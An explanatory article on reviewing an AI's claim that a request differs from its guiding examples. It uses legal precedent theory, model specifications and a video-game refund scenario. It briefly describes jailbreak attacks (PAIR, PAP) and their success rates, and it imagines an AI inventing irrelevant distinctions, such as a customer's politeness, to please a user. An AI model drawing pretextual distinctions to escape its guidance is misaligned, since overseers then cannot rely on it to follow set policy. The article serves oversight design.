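# Escalation and review when an AI claims a request differs from its guiding examples

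## Guiding examples, and what it means to distinguish them

AI companies steer their systems with both general rules and worked examples. A guiding example pairs a past or invented request with a response that someone judged right for it, which the AI should follow in similar cases. Teachers of law, medicine and business have long used cases because it is seldom clear how a general rule applies to a messy set of facts. In the 2020s, researchers and developers applied this practice to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

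An AI that follows examples has to decide which requests are similar to them. Sometimes it will make a claimed distinction, a term adapted from law, by stating that a request differs from the nearest example in a way that justifies a different response. A departure is a response that differs from the one the nearest example would lead to, whether or not the AI says so. Some claimed distinctions are sound. Others are unfounded, either because the stated difference is untrue or because it is true but gives no reason for a different response. Whoever runs the system therefore needs a way to check the claim and to decide what to do with the example afterwards.

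### How examples reach an AI

A developer can include examples in a written specification, put them into the model's training data, or keep them in a store from which software fetches the closest matches to each request. The choice strongly affects how easily a reviewer can later check a distinction. When software places a retrieved example in front of the model, a reviewer can compare the example, the request and the response side by side. An example used in training can't be isolated this way, because it altered the model's parameters along with thousands of others. The reviewer can only infer from the model's behaviour whether it learned the intended lesson. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) lists, among the reasons OpenAI's models fall short of their specification, that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in situations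 unlike the ones it trained on.

Correction also takes longer after training. If the model has learned the wrong lesson, fixing that may require another round of training, whereas an edit to an example store can take effect with the next request.

### What standing published specifications give to examples

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The version of October 27, 2025 assigns a level of authority to every instruction. Root rules come only from the Spec, and no one can override them in a conversation. Next come system rules, which OpenAI can vary by product, then instructions from developers (the firms that build on the model), then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks for the speech of a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against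 swearing.

An instruction has the authority level of the section or message that contains it. Examples have no separate level. An example under a root rule seems to have that rule's authority, and an example under a guideline can presumably be overridden as easily as the guideline. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a later revision, dated August 18, 2026, but its main changes concern teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own limits, not the authority of examples.

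In its March 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI calls the examples "interpretive aids". Each is a short prompt, often close to a decision boundary, and usually comes with one response that complies with the Spec and one that violates it. In one example, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response supplies the plan, and the violating response insists that the user justify the venture ethically. OpenAI keeps the examples few and removes unneeded complexity so that the central conflict is clear. It also compares the Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and so needs case law to fill it out. This comparison slightly overstates the examples' authority, because a higher court's ruling in a common-law system binds the courts below it, while the Spec's examples only help readers understand its binding rules.

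A model that distinguishes an example claims that the example never covered the request, whereas a model that overrides an instruction accepts that the instruction applied but lets something else prevail. OpenAI regulates overriding much more closely than distinguishing, which is a matter of interpretation. It does have one rule of interpretation that bears directly on claimed distinctions. The model should not let lower-level content shape its reading of higher-level principles, and its own earlier messages count as lower-level content. A distinction the model drew earlier therefore does not support the same distinction now.

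On this ladder, tool outputs and quoted text carry no authority by default, so past decisions that the model retrieves from an example store as search results rank below even a guideline, unless a higher instruction tells the model to follow them. Since the October 2025 revision, however, models may in some cases treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, according to OpenAI's release notes, where that suits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

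Clean examples are easy to learn from, but an AI can easily claim that a real request differs from them. Real requests include details that the examples leave out, and any of those details could be grounds for a distinction. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the examples in an earlier version of the spec were often set in the "most convenient world", which made them too easy to show where the line lies.

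*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of how closely its models follow the Spec as a whole. GPT-5 Thinking graded 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses and judged GPT-5.4 Thinking compliant in 87% of them. Guo and Wolfe describe the prompts as simple and everyday rather than adversarial, and they warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. Even with the Spec, the grader was more accurate when each prompt came with a short note on the crux of the case, which is help that a model lacks when it decides alone whether an example covers a request.

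The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on explanation and judgement than on fixed rules, apart from a short list of absolute prohibitions. It takes precedence over any more specific guideline or training target that conflicts with it. Where the text leaves a question open, Claude should prefer the reading that makes the whole document most coherent. Anthropic's views about particular cases are evidence for that reading, along with the text and the stated reasons, but readers can still disagree about what a given case implies.

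### Proposals to guide AI by cases

Several researchers want cases to carry more weight than this. *Case Repositories*, by Feng, Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington (2023), describes how a community could build a collection of example cases. The researchers tried the method on legal advice, starting with 33 seed cases, many from a Reddit forum where people ask legal questions. They then held six online workshops with 20 legal experts to learn which facts would change the experts' views of the right response. One seed case came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data. The experts wanted to know, among other things, whether minors played the games, whether the advertisers also collected data, and whether the company operated in states with privacy laws.

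GPT-4 then wrote variations of each case along these dimensions. In one variation the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect their own, and in a third they share it with the company. In the last step, members of the public rate the appropriateness and likely harm of five kinds of response to each case, from a content warning to a specific answer with facts. Using the finished repository to steer a model remained a proposal.

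The experts' dimensions could help reviewers judge an AI's claim that a request differs from its guiding examples, though Feng and colleagues did not design them for this. They are a list of differences that matter, which people drew up in advance. An AI that claims a distinction along one of those dimensions has some support for it, and a reviewer could treat any other difference with more suspicion. But the list will never be complete, and some new cases matter precisely because they depend on a fact that no one thought to list.

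In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024), a law professor, proposes that the citizens of a jurisdiction draft and ratify an AI constitution, and that developers train every powerful model used there on it. An AI Court would hear complaints that a system had violated the constitution and publish its rulings in a repository of precedents. If the court found that a lending system had turned down qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than white applicants with similar finances, developers would train later models on that ruling. A model could cite the precedents behind a decision, and people who disagreed could answer that the precedent was wrong or that their own case was "meaningfully different".

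In this scheme, the people affected by a decision argue that their case differs from the precedent, and the AI has to defend applying it. When the AI itself claims that a case differs, it should have to defend that claim instead. Abiri offers the design as a thought experiment and acknowledges that collecting and debating precedents is slow, which makes it better suited to training new models than to supervising deployed ones, since no one can retrain those constantly.

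Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, offers a theory of why past cases leave so much undecided. A judge looks for the pattern in past decisions and extends it to the new case, and a language model does something structurally similar with its training data. For both, several different rules may fit the same past decisions equally well. The decision-maker must then choose by appeal to values such as fairness or good policy, and those values matter more the further the new case lies from the old ones. Precedent must still constrain the decision, and Caputo quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah for the point that a system of precedent makes judges follow some decisions they disagree with. An AI that found a distinction every time it disliked the result would not be constrained by its examples.

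### Short rules with cases, against long rules

Whether cases guide a model better than detailed rules is partly an empirical question, which Jin, Wu and colleagues tested in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (January 2026). They started from deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method in which a model reasons over written safety rules before it answers. They argue that rules alone handle context badly. For example, a rule against helping with any cyberattack would stop a model from helping a teacher who wants students to attack a simple website that the class hosts.

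Jin and colleagues gave models either a long set of safety rules, which the model had to cite, or a brief instruction to reflect on social norms and the law, together with illustrative cases. They then sent harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT, disguised by two known attacks. In PAIR, a second model keeps rewording the request until the target model complies. The version of PAP they used wraps the request in a false account of the facts, so it is a fair imitation of a user giving an AI an unfounded distinction. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better.

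| Model | Attack | No safety prompt | Long rules | Short rules with cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | PAIR | 44.4 | 78.3 | 72.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | PAP | 19.4 | 62.3 | 55.6 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | PAIR | 33.6 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | PAP | 39.3 | 51.1 | 38.8 |
| Deepthought-8B | PAIR | 84.0 | 55.8 | 48.4 |
| Deepthought-8B | PAP | 48.7 | 26.9 | 19.8 |

Short rules with cases beat long rules in every row. But on the smaller LLaMA model, both prompts did much worse than no safety prompt, and only Deepthought, which reasons before it answers, gained clearly from either. The long rules also made all three models less helpful on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that can look harmful. Jin and colleagues suspect that rules make a model react to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

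Training gave a similar ranking. After fine-tuning on 500 examples of reasoning, PAIR succeeded against LLaMA-3-8B in 38.0% of attempts when the reasoning came from detailed rules, and in 30.5% when it came from short rules with cases. For Deepthought the two figures were nearly the same, at 79.9% and 78.6%. Jin and colleagues ultimately recommend case-augmented deliberative alignment, which adds reinforcement learning that rewards the model for good answers to harmful requests. This cut PAIR's success rate against LLaMA to 20.4%, and the model answered slightly more of the harmless XSTest requests than before (89.1% against 88.0%). That last comparison did not include detailed rules.

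Two features of the study's design limit what it can show about examples. The prompts differed in the length of their rules as well as in whether they included cases, and the study did not test short rules alone, so some of the advantage may come from brevity. Training rewarded the model for refusing with some reasoning attached, regardless of the reasoning's quality, and used only harmful requests. It did not reward the model for noticing that a request only resembled a forbidden one. The models were also small and old. The LLaMA-3 models and Deepthought date from 2024, and systems in use by late 2026 are far more capable. The ranking may well hold for those systems, but the study cannot show that it does.

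### The legal terms

Courts have dealt for centuries with claims that a case differs from earlier ones, and their terms are useful here. A precedent is an earlier decision that later courts treat as an example or rule for similar cases. A court distinguishes a precedent when it finds that the earlier case differed in a fact that mattered to the outcome, so the precedent does not govern the present case. The precedent remains valid for the cases it does cover.

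In an appeal, the losing party asks a higher court to review a decision. US federal appeals courts normally hear cases in panels of three judges. In en banc review, the full court, or a larger panel in the largest circuit, hears the case instead, and its ruling binds later three-judge panels. Before deciding a case, a court that is unsure what a law means can send a certified question to the court with the final say on that law. For example, a federal court may ask a state's supreme court about an unsettled point of state law.

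An AI has to distinguish requests from its guiding examples because no two requests are identical. If it followed an example only when every fact matched, it would never follow one, and if it ignored all differences, it would treat the teacher's classroom exercise as a crime. But because some difference always exists, anyone who wants one can find it. Feng and colleagues note that modern scholars turned against casuistry, the old practice of moral reasoning from particular cases, because it is easy to manipulate. Courts limit this risk with an opposing party who attacks the distinction, written reasons that others can read, and the possibility of reversal. An AI in a private conversation has none of these safeguards unless someone builds them, and often the only other participant is a user who would like the distinction to succeed.

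### A refund request

In a scenario adapted from research on refund decisions, an online video game shop lets an AI handle refund requests. A customer bought a game 9 days ago and has played it for 3 hours. An update then removed a mode that the shop had advertised, and the customer wants a refund. The shop's policy guarantees refunds only to customers who have played for less than 2 hours, and leaves all other requests to discretion. The stored examples include three similar requests, all denied, one of them from an account banned from the game. The AI replies that this request is different and proposes a refund.

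It may be right. The customer paid for something that the game no longer contains, and that is a plausible reason to use the discretion that the policy allows. But the ban distinguishes only one of the three earlier denials from this request, so an AI that relied on the ban would still have to account for the other two. The 3 hours of play put the customer outside the guarantee, but they don't settle whether to grant a discretionary refund. Much depends on why the shop denied the other requests. If none of them followed the removal of an advertised feature, the denials are equally consistent with a rule against all refunds after 2 hours and with a rule that makes an exception when the game has changed for the worse. The three denials aren't enough to determine which rule applies, which is a small example of Caputo's problem.

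A careful reviewer would also check whether the update removed the mode or only moved it to another menu, and whether the customer played most of the 3 hours before or after the update. Many differences are real but irrelevant, such as the customer writing politely, the game having a different title, or the request coming on a Sunday. An AI inclined to please the customer could present any of them as if it mattered.

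### The route through review

No published system appears to take such a claim through every stage of review, but the stages are easy to describe. The AI would first state the difference in a form that someone can check: the update removed an advertised mode, and no earlier denial involved such a change. If the policy's meaning were in doubt, the AI could ask the guidance authors, who have the authority to write and change the rules and examples, before it answered the customer. This step is the counterpart of the certified question. If the AI granted the refund, it would log the departure so that a later audit could find it.

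A first reviewer, either a classifier (a model trained to sort cases) or a second language model, would check the claim before any person saw it. Claims that it rejected, or on which competent reviewers disagreed, would become contested cases and go to a human reviewer. If people could not settle a case, several of them would decide it together in a panel review, like an en banc hearing, and their decision would bind later cases. A shop might convene a panel once hundreds of customers had asked about the same update, but probably not over the price of one game. The guidance authors could then add the decision to the example store, or rewrite the policy so that the next customer's request no longer depended on distinguishing it from an example.

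## Stating the claimed difference so that it can be checked

No one else can check a bare claim that "this request is different." A reviewer needs to know which guiding example the AI set aside, which fact differs, whether anyone verified that fact or the user only asserted it, why the fact matters to the example's purpose, and what response follows. There seems to be no standard form for such a claim, but a completed one for the refund request at the video game shop might look like this.

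| Item | The refund claim |
|---|---|
| Examples set aside | Three denials of refunds to customers who had played for more than 2 hours |
| Fact that differs | An update removed an advertised mode after this customer bought the game; the records of the three denials mention no such change |
| Evidence | The update notes confirm the removal; only the customer's word supports the statement that they bought the game for that mode |
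| Why it matters | The denials appear to stop people from enjoying a game and then getting their money back; this customer can no longer use something they paid for |
| Response | A full refund instead of a denial |

An AI that has to name all three denials can't quietly pick the one that is easiest to distinguish, which is the banned customer's.

The evidence matters because the user often supplies the facts and may invent them, as in one of the attacks that Jin and colleagues tested. Old records can also be incomplete. The three records mention no removed mode, but the employee who denied those requests may never have asked why the customers were unhappy. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) discusses the same problem in courts. If a court doesn't know whether an animal was on a leash, it can conclude that the animal was loose only by assuming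 that whatever the record omits did not happen. That assumption is safe only for some kinds of fact.

A true but irrelevant difference, such as the customer's polite tone, is caught only when the AI has to explain why it matters, since no plausible purpose of the denials involves manners. Stating the proposed response separately is useful because a real difference may justify less than the AI proposes. A missing mode, for example, might justify store credit or a partial refund. The AI should also complete the claim before it answers the customer, because a self-report written afterward can easily become a justification for the answer.

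### Marking past cases: Case Law Grounding

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a simpler version of this idea. Software converts the new case and the past cases into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and fetches the closest past cases, 15 in the main experiments. The decision-maker goes through these one at a time and marks each "precedent" or "doesn't apply". A precedent supports a similar decision because its circumstances are substantially similar. A case doesn't apply if it differs in some critical respect, so that the argument for the old decision would not hold for the new case. The procedure then adopts the most common decision among the precedents, and the closest case breaks any tie.

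Marking a case "doesn't apply" amounts to claiming a distinction, and Chen and Zhang note that lawyers would call such a case "distinguished". They also point out that a case can fail to apply and still have the same outcome as the new one. For example, the involvement of a minor might change the argument in a legal case without changing the judgment. So if the AI shows that the three denials don't apply, it has removed a reason to deny the refund but hasn't yet given a reason to pay it. Even if a decision-maker rejects all 15 cases, Chen and Zhang's procedure falls back on the decision in the closest one.

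Chen and Zhang tried the procedure on two tasks: deciding whether to keep or remove Reddit comments, and rating the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. They recruited 35 people from three Reddit communities and 60 from Prolific, a site for paid study participants. Some judged using past cases, and others using the community's published rules or a list of rating guidelines. A moderation decision counted as accurate if it matched the moderators' actual decision, and a toxicity rating if it matched the average rating from people with similar experience of toxic posts. Chen and Zhang then repeated the comparison with a language model, GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives the gain in accuracy from cases over rules, in percentage points.

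| Group | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: raters who had often seen toxic posts but never been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity: raters who had seen them and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Moderation: r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Moderation: r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Moderation: r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 | 10.6 |

All the differences were statistically significant except those in the last row. Chen and Zhang suspect this is because that community's moderators tend to let doubtful comments stand.

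The participants who worked from cases also gave a final verdict that didn't have to follow the precedents they had chosen. In the four groups where the procedure beat the rules, these free verdicts were not significantly better than the rules, so people there apparently gained from past cases only when their choice of precedents settled the outcome. The reverse happened in r/AmItheAsshole, where the free verdicts beat the rules by 20 points. This is some evidence for making guiding examples binding on an AI instead of only showing them to it. But Chen and Zhang could not run this comparison on GPT-4 Turbo, because they couldn't fit all the precedents into a single prompt.

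The study is small. Participants judged comments in batches of ten, and the human result for r/Coronavirus comes from a single batch. Because the study measured final decisions, it doesn't show how often a "doesn't apply" mark was justified. To save labour, Chen and Zhang asked decision-makers whether a case applied, but not why. The instructions for GPT-4 Turbo were even looser, calling a past comment's decision relevant if the two comments had "some similarities".

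GPT-4 Turbo dates from late 2023, although the paper appeared in August 2025. Models in use in 2026 are far more capable and accept much longer prompts, so the accuracy gains are weak evidence of how a current system would perform, and the missing test of free verdicts should now be easy to run. The later experiments by Jin and colleagues had results in the same direction, but they dealt with harmful requests, not moderation.

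### Checking a distinction against recorded reasons

If an AI says only that an example "doesn't apply", a reviewer can see that it set the example aside, but not whether it was entitled to. The philosopher John Horty developed a more exacting test, the reason model of precedent, the subject of his book *The Logic of Precedent* (2025). The model describes each case by its factors, facts that count for one side or the other. It records a decision as all the factors present, the outcome, and the reason the court gave, made up of one or more factors on the winning side.

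When the court decides the case, it ranks its stated reason above the losing side's factors, taken individually or together. Any reason that adds more factors for the winning side is stronger, so it also ranks above them. A later court may reach a decision only if the ranking it creates is consistent with all the earlier ones. Rankings are inconsistent if they place each of two reasons above the other. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty argues that courts are best understood as building a shared order of priority among reasons, one case at a time, rather than as making rules and then modifying them.

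In the shop example, suppose a reviewer reopens the file on the banned customer and finds that this customer's game had also lost an advertised mode. The AI can then no longer cite the removed mode as a difference between that denied request and the new one, so the ban is the only difference left. The old request had the removed mode (M) in favour of a refund, and more than 2 hours of play (P) and the ban (B) against it. The new request has M in favour and only P against.

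If the AI approves the refund because of the removed mode, it ranks M above P. Whether it may do that depends on the reason recorded for the old denial.

| Recorded reason for the denial | Ranking from the denial | Ranking from the approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play and ban together | {M} < {P, B} | {P} < {M} | Consistent, so the AI may approve |
| Play alone | {M} < {P} | {P} < {M} | Inconsistent, so the AI may not approve |

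In the first row, the two decisions are consistent because a removed mode outweighs 3 hours of play unless the shop has banned the player. In the second row, the shop has already decided that excess play outweighs a removed mode. Although that case involved a ban, the ban wasn't part of the reason for the decision, so its absence from the new request makes no difference.

The shorter reason constrains later decisions more because, as Mullins explains, a reason applies only to cases that have all of its factors. A reason with just one factor therefore applies wherever that factor is present.

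If the shop recorded no reason, a much weaker check remains. Horty calls it the result model, and lawyers would recognise it as reasoning *a fortiori*, from one case to another that is at least as strong. As *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) briefly explains, a new case has to follow an old one only if the new case has every factor that supported the old outcome and no additional factor against it. The new customer isn't banned, so the request lacks a factor that supported the denial. The AI may therefore approve the refund, even if the shop had denied the old request because of play alone.

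*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) shows that the result model is a special case of the reason model, in which every recorded reason includes all the factors on the winning side. Leaving the reason blank therefore has the same effect as recording the longest possible reason. An example store that contains only requests and responses can't support the check in the table above, however many examples it holds, because the two rows differ only in the recorded reason.

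The basic reason model makes two other assumptions that an example store may not satisfy. First, it treats a factor as either present or absent, so 3 hours and 300 hours of play both count as P. Extended versions allow for degrees, but Mullins leaves them aside. Second, it assumes that past decisions are consistent with each other, but a shop with several employees may well have both granted and denied refunds on the same facts. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, explores a more general version, suggested by Horty, that drops the consistency assumption and still gives sensible results.

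This theory is about courts, and its use in AI systems is at an early stage. The Vienna research funder WWTF supports AXAIS, a project that Horty leads with the logician Ciabattoni and the AI researcher Mateis. The project's goal is to translate large bodies of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use and explain, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

### Consistency is not relevance

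Even with complete records, an AI needs only one new factor to depart from an example. Mullins illustrates this with an airline that refused to carry a passenger's pet crocodile. The crocodile was restrained, on a leash or in a cage, which counted for the passenger, but the court ruled for the airline because the animal was a safety or hygiene risk. Another passenger wants to bring a dog that is also restrained and a risk, but is an assistance animal. A court can rule for this passenger on the ground that the dog is an assistance animal, a reason the first court never had to weigh. It can't rely on the restraint, because the first court ranked the risk above it.

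Most people would call that a good distinction, but the AI can draw bad ones just as freely. Suppose again that the shop denied the banned customer's refund because of excess play alone, so the AI can't give the removed mode as its reason for approving the new request. The AI now adds that the new customer wrote politely, lists this as a factor in favour of a refund, and gives it as the reason for approval instead. No earlier decision ranked politeness below excess play, so the approval is consistent and passes the formal test, just as the distinction based on the assistance dog does.

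The test can't separate them because it applies only after someone has decided which facts count as factors and which side each one favours. In Mullins's presentation, factors are by definition facts that bear on the decision, so an AI that writes its own list of factors has already settled the question of relevance in its own favour.

So a reviewer also has to ask whether the new factor is true and whether it is relevant. To judge whether it is true, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the conversation where that is available, because an invented difference passes the consistency test as easily as a real one.

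Relevance is harder to check, but a reviewer can imagine the earlier case with the factor added. If the shop would still have denied the earlier request had that customer been polite, politeness is no reason to treat the new one differently. A reviewer can also ask how the fact supports the outcome. The basic reason model connects facts directly to outcomes, but Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, defend a version with intermediate steps between the two. In the refund case, the removal of a mode supports the intermediate conclusion that the customer didn't get what the shop had advertised, which supports a refund. It's hard to see what intermediate conclusion politeness could support. The logic doesn't settle whether a language model can make such judgements reliably, so that has to be tested.

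A reviewer should be especially careful when the new factor is only the absence of an old one. The AI could list "this customer is not banned" as a reason for a refund, and approval would then be consistent with the old denial even if that denial rested on play alone. An absence can be a reason. As Mullins notes, the fact that an animal is loose does seem to count against letting it on a plane. But he also gives a case where an absence is not a reason. If a company bribed a rival's employee, that supports the rival's claim that the company stole its trade secrets, yet the fact that a company bribed nobody does not count in its favour. The lack of a ban looks more like the lack of a bribe, because most customers have never been banned and nobody would refund them for that.

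### Is the constraint too weak?

In the reason model, distinguishing a precedent weakens the constraint from that precedent but adds to the constraint that the whole collection places on later decisions. This is the main reply, which Mullins takes from Horty, to the objection that the model constrains very little if one new factor is enough and an AI can nearly always find one. For example, a court that rules for the passenger with the assistance dog adds a new ranking, in which an assistance animal outweighs the risk. If the next passenger brings an assistance dog that poses the same risk, the court has to rule for that passenger too, unless it finds a new factor on the airline's side.

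Reviewers can use the same reasoning to expose trivial distinctions. If the AI approves a refund because the customer was polite, it has ranked politeness above excess play. It must then refund the next polite customer who has played too long, even if that customer's game works perfectly, unless some new factor counts against the refund. No shop would want that, so the reviewer has a good argument for rejecting the distinction without needing a general theory of relevance.

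How much this helps with an AI depends on the records. An AI that handles thousands of separate conversations could accept politeness as a reason in one and ignore it in the next. No one would notice the contradiction unless both decisions and their reasons went into the example store and something compared them. Even then, the AI could avoid its earlier commitment by finding a new factor that favors the opposite decision. The reply shows that constraint builds up over many decisions, but this doesn't help much when a reviewer has to judge a single one.

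Another reply is that the alternatives are no better. Some legal theorists hold that precedents lay down strict rules and that reasoning by analogy is too loose to constrain anyone. Rigoni (2014), in *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*, answers that their criticisms apply at least as well to rule-based theories, and that those theories ignore the practice of distinguishing, which reason-based theories can explain. The shop seems to face a similar problem with rules. A strict rule against refunds after 2 hours of play would constrain the AI, but it would also deny a refund to the customer whose game had lost an advertised mode. Once the shop allows an exception for that customer, it has to decide which other exceptions to allow, and so faces the problem of relevance again. This reply defends the reason model against its rivals, but it doesn't make the model itself any stronger.

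Both replies assume that the recorded reasons stay fixed. Suppose the shop recorded excess play as its reason for denying the banned customer's refund. The AI might argue that, since that customer was also banned, the denial must really have rested on both facts. Mullins calls this move restrictive reinterpretation, and judges do make it. The English doctrine of common employment, since abolished, protected employers from liability when one employee injured another. The House of Lords avoided the doctrine by reading the earlier cases as if they covered only employees who worked together on the same activity.

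Reinterpretation can look much like distinguishing, but it removes a ranking from the collection, whereas distinguishing adds one. Mullins proves that if courts could reinterpret reasons without limit, every recorded reason would eventually include all the factors favoring the winning side, and the reason model would become equivalent to the result model. An AI with the same freedom could undo the benefit of recording reasons.

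Mullins treats reinterpretation as a limited form of overruling, not as something always wrong. It is limited because the later court can't change the old outcome or rely on facts that were not in the old case. A court still needs a special power to reinterpret, whereas it is free to distinguish because the earlier court decided only the case before it. Mullins also accepts that a court's exact wording may constrain later courts only informally, through the way other decisions have read it. An example store can be stricter. The AI could be free to distinguish an example, while only the guidance authors could rewrite the reason recorded with it. If the AI thinks the denial was really based on the ban, it can suggest that to them, but until they agree, excess play alone remains the recorded reason and the new customer doesn't get the refund.

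## Asking the authors of the guidance before acting

Some claimed distinctions depend on what the guidance means, so investigating the request further won't settle them. The shop's AI can confirm from the update notes that a mode is gone, but it can't learn from them whether the shop meant its discretion to cover such a loss. It could find out by asking the people who wrote the policy before it answers the customer. Courts have long sent each other certified questions for the same reason.

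### Who may ask, and who must

US federal courts often apply state law, for example when a citizen of one state sues a citizen of another. If the state's supreme court has never ruled on the question, the federal judges have to predict what it would decide. Florida became the first state to offer an alternative in 1945, when its legislature authorised the Florida Supreme Court to answer questions from federal appellate courts, according to *Constitutional Authority for Interjurisdictional Certifications of Questions of Law*, a survey of state rules by the North Carolina General Statutes Commission.

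*Certification Comes of Age* (Ripple and Gallagher, 2020) describes how the practice spread after *Lehman Brothers v. Schein* (1974). A federal appeals court in New York had decided that Florida's supreme court would "probably" follow a New York decision. The US Supreme Court told the appeals judges to reconsider whether to ask the Florida court, because they were "outsiders" to Florida law, but left the choice to them. By 2020 every state except North Carolina accepted questions from federal courts. Some states accept them from any federal court, while Illinois accepts them only from the US Supreme Court and its own federal court of appeals.

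Lenaerts (2026) explains in *A Constructive Dialogue* that any national court may ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what EU law means, but a court of last instance, whose decisions cannot be appealed, must ask. The duty falls on these courts because their mistakes can become settled national case law. Under the 1982 *Cilfit* judgment, they are exempt if the question is irrelevant to the outcome, the CJEU has already answered it, or the answer is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt.

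The CJEU's *Remling* judgment (2026) concerned a Moroccan man with a Dutch wife and children who wanted a residence permit. The Dutch Council of State thought the answer to his question of EU law was clear and planned to dismiss his appeal with a short standard formula. Its immigration chamber had issued 11,047 judgments from 2020 to 2023, 85% of them with such summary reasons, and it objected that explaining every refusal to refer a question to the CJEU would take too long. The CJEU held that a court of last instance must say, specifically and concretely, why an exception to the duty to refer applies, even if nobody requested a referral, as long as a party relied on EU law.

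An AI could have a similar duty to record, whenever it decided not to ask, whether the question was irrelevant, already answered or obvious. The Dutch court's objection has less force here, because a language model can write such a note in seconds. But that also makes the note weaker evidence that the model considered the question.

US courts of appeals can also send questions to the US Supreme Court. The practice goes back to 1802, when Congress let circuit courts certify questions on which their judges had split. Vladeck notes in *Certificates of Division* that this was often the only way to get a particular question before the full Supreme Court, especially in criminal cases. Under the modern statute, a court of appeals may certify any question of law on which it wants instructions. Two judges on a three-judge panel are enough to do so, according to *Federal Appellate Judges Can Petition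 the Supreme Court to Review a Question* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

### Framing the question

A certified question concerns law, so the court that asks it has to deal with the facts first. Delaware's supreme court refuses a question if facts that matter to it are still in dispute. The CJEU expects a summary of the facts as the national court has found them, or at least of the facts that the question assumes. *Preliminary ruling references* (Düsterhaus, 2025), a set of training slides for national judges, lists the other parts of a request: the relevant national law, the reasons for asking, and questions that make sense on their own. About 10 pages is often enough. If a required part is missing, the CJEU may dismiss the request.

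State rules also generally require that no controlling precedent exists and that the answer will or may "be determinative" of the case. Courts disagree about how strict the second requirement is. Wyoming's supreme court has held that its answer should leave the other court with nothing to do but apply it and enter judgment. Other state courts will answer even if doing so could resolve only one of several claims.

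A national court may also tell the CJEU how it would answer the question. Petrić (2024) points out that some courts do this at the CJEU's invitation. A proposed answer saves work when the higher court agrees with it, and it shows how the lower court would have decided alone. But a busy reader may approve any answer that is proposed, and this is probably more likely when the author is a language model that can argue fluently for any answer.

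### Refusals, answers and delays

State supreme courts can decline a question. If they answer, their answer is definitive on that point of state law, and the federal court then decides the rest of the case. The CJEU's interpretation also binds the court that asked for it. The US Supreme Court may give binding instructions or decide the whole case itself, but in practice it does neither.

| Route | Questions | Time to an answer |
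|---|---|---|
| Federal appeals courts to state supreme courts | 228 in about five years to 2020 | Just over 9 months, in four recent cases |
| National courts to the CJEU | 580 in 2025 | 16.9 months on average; 3.4 months under the urgent procedure |
| Courts of appeals to the US Supreme Court | 8 answered from 1946 to 2017 | None accepted since 1981 |

The first row totals unofficial counts that Ripple and Gallagher made for each federal circuit by searching a legal database. A similar search for 1990 to 1994 found 191 questions, so use of the procedure seems to have grown. But all of the growth came from the Ninth Circuit, which went from 23 questions to 84, while the total for the other circuits fell. California, the largest state in the Ninth Circuit, began to accept questions only after 1995. The nine-month delay is an average for the Seventh Circuit, where Ripple is a judge, and he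 and Gallagher warn that it may not be representative. Studies using data from the 1960s and 1970s found an average delay of a year or more.

The European figures come from the CJEU's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice* for 2025. The 580 requests were the most in five years, and they exclude another 65, on subjects such as value added tax and delayed flights, that now go to a lower EU court. In the same document, Gaudissart attributes much of Italy's total of 110 requests to the question of how to decide whether an asylum seeker comes from a "safe country of origin". Half of the Italian requests arrived in one month. The CJEU can join similar requests, and the 561 it closed in 2025 amounted to 458 separate cases. An AI that serves thousands of customers would need to join similar requests too, because one careless update could raise the same question in hundreds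 of conversations on the same day.

A court normally stays (suspends) a case while it waits for an answer. The Dutch court in *Remling* asked its question in December 2023 and got its answer 27 months later. When a case involves a person in custody, the EU treaty requires the CJEU to act "with the minimum of delay" (text reproduced in Klages, 2025). The CJEU also has an urgent procedure, but in 2025 it granted only four of 32 requests for it.

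Lower courts have almost stopped sending questions to the US Supreme Court, which is a warning to anyone who designs such a channel for an AI. In 2009, the judges of the Fifth Circuit split 9 to 9 over whether the time limit had expired for prosecuting James Ford Seale for a 1964 kidnapping. A majority voted to certify the question to the Supreme Court, which dismissed it. Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Scalia, called the question "narrow, debatable, and important" and said the answer might decide other old cases of racial violence. Several scholars read the certification statute as obliging the Court to answer, but nobody can enforce that obligation. According to a Volokh Conspiracy post, few lower court judges are now likely to try certifying a question. The people who write an AI's guidance could destroy their own channel in the same way, by leaving the AI's questions unanswered until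 developers stopped sending them.

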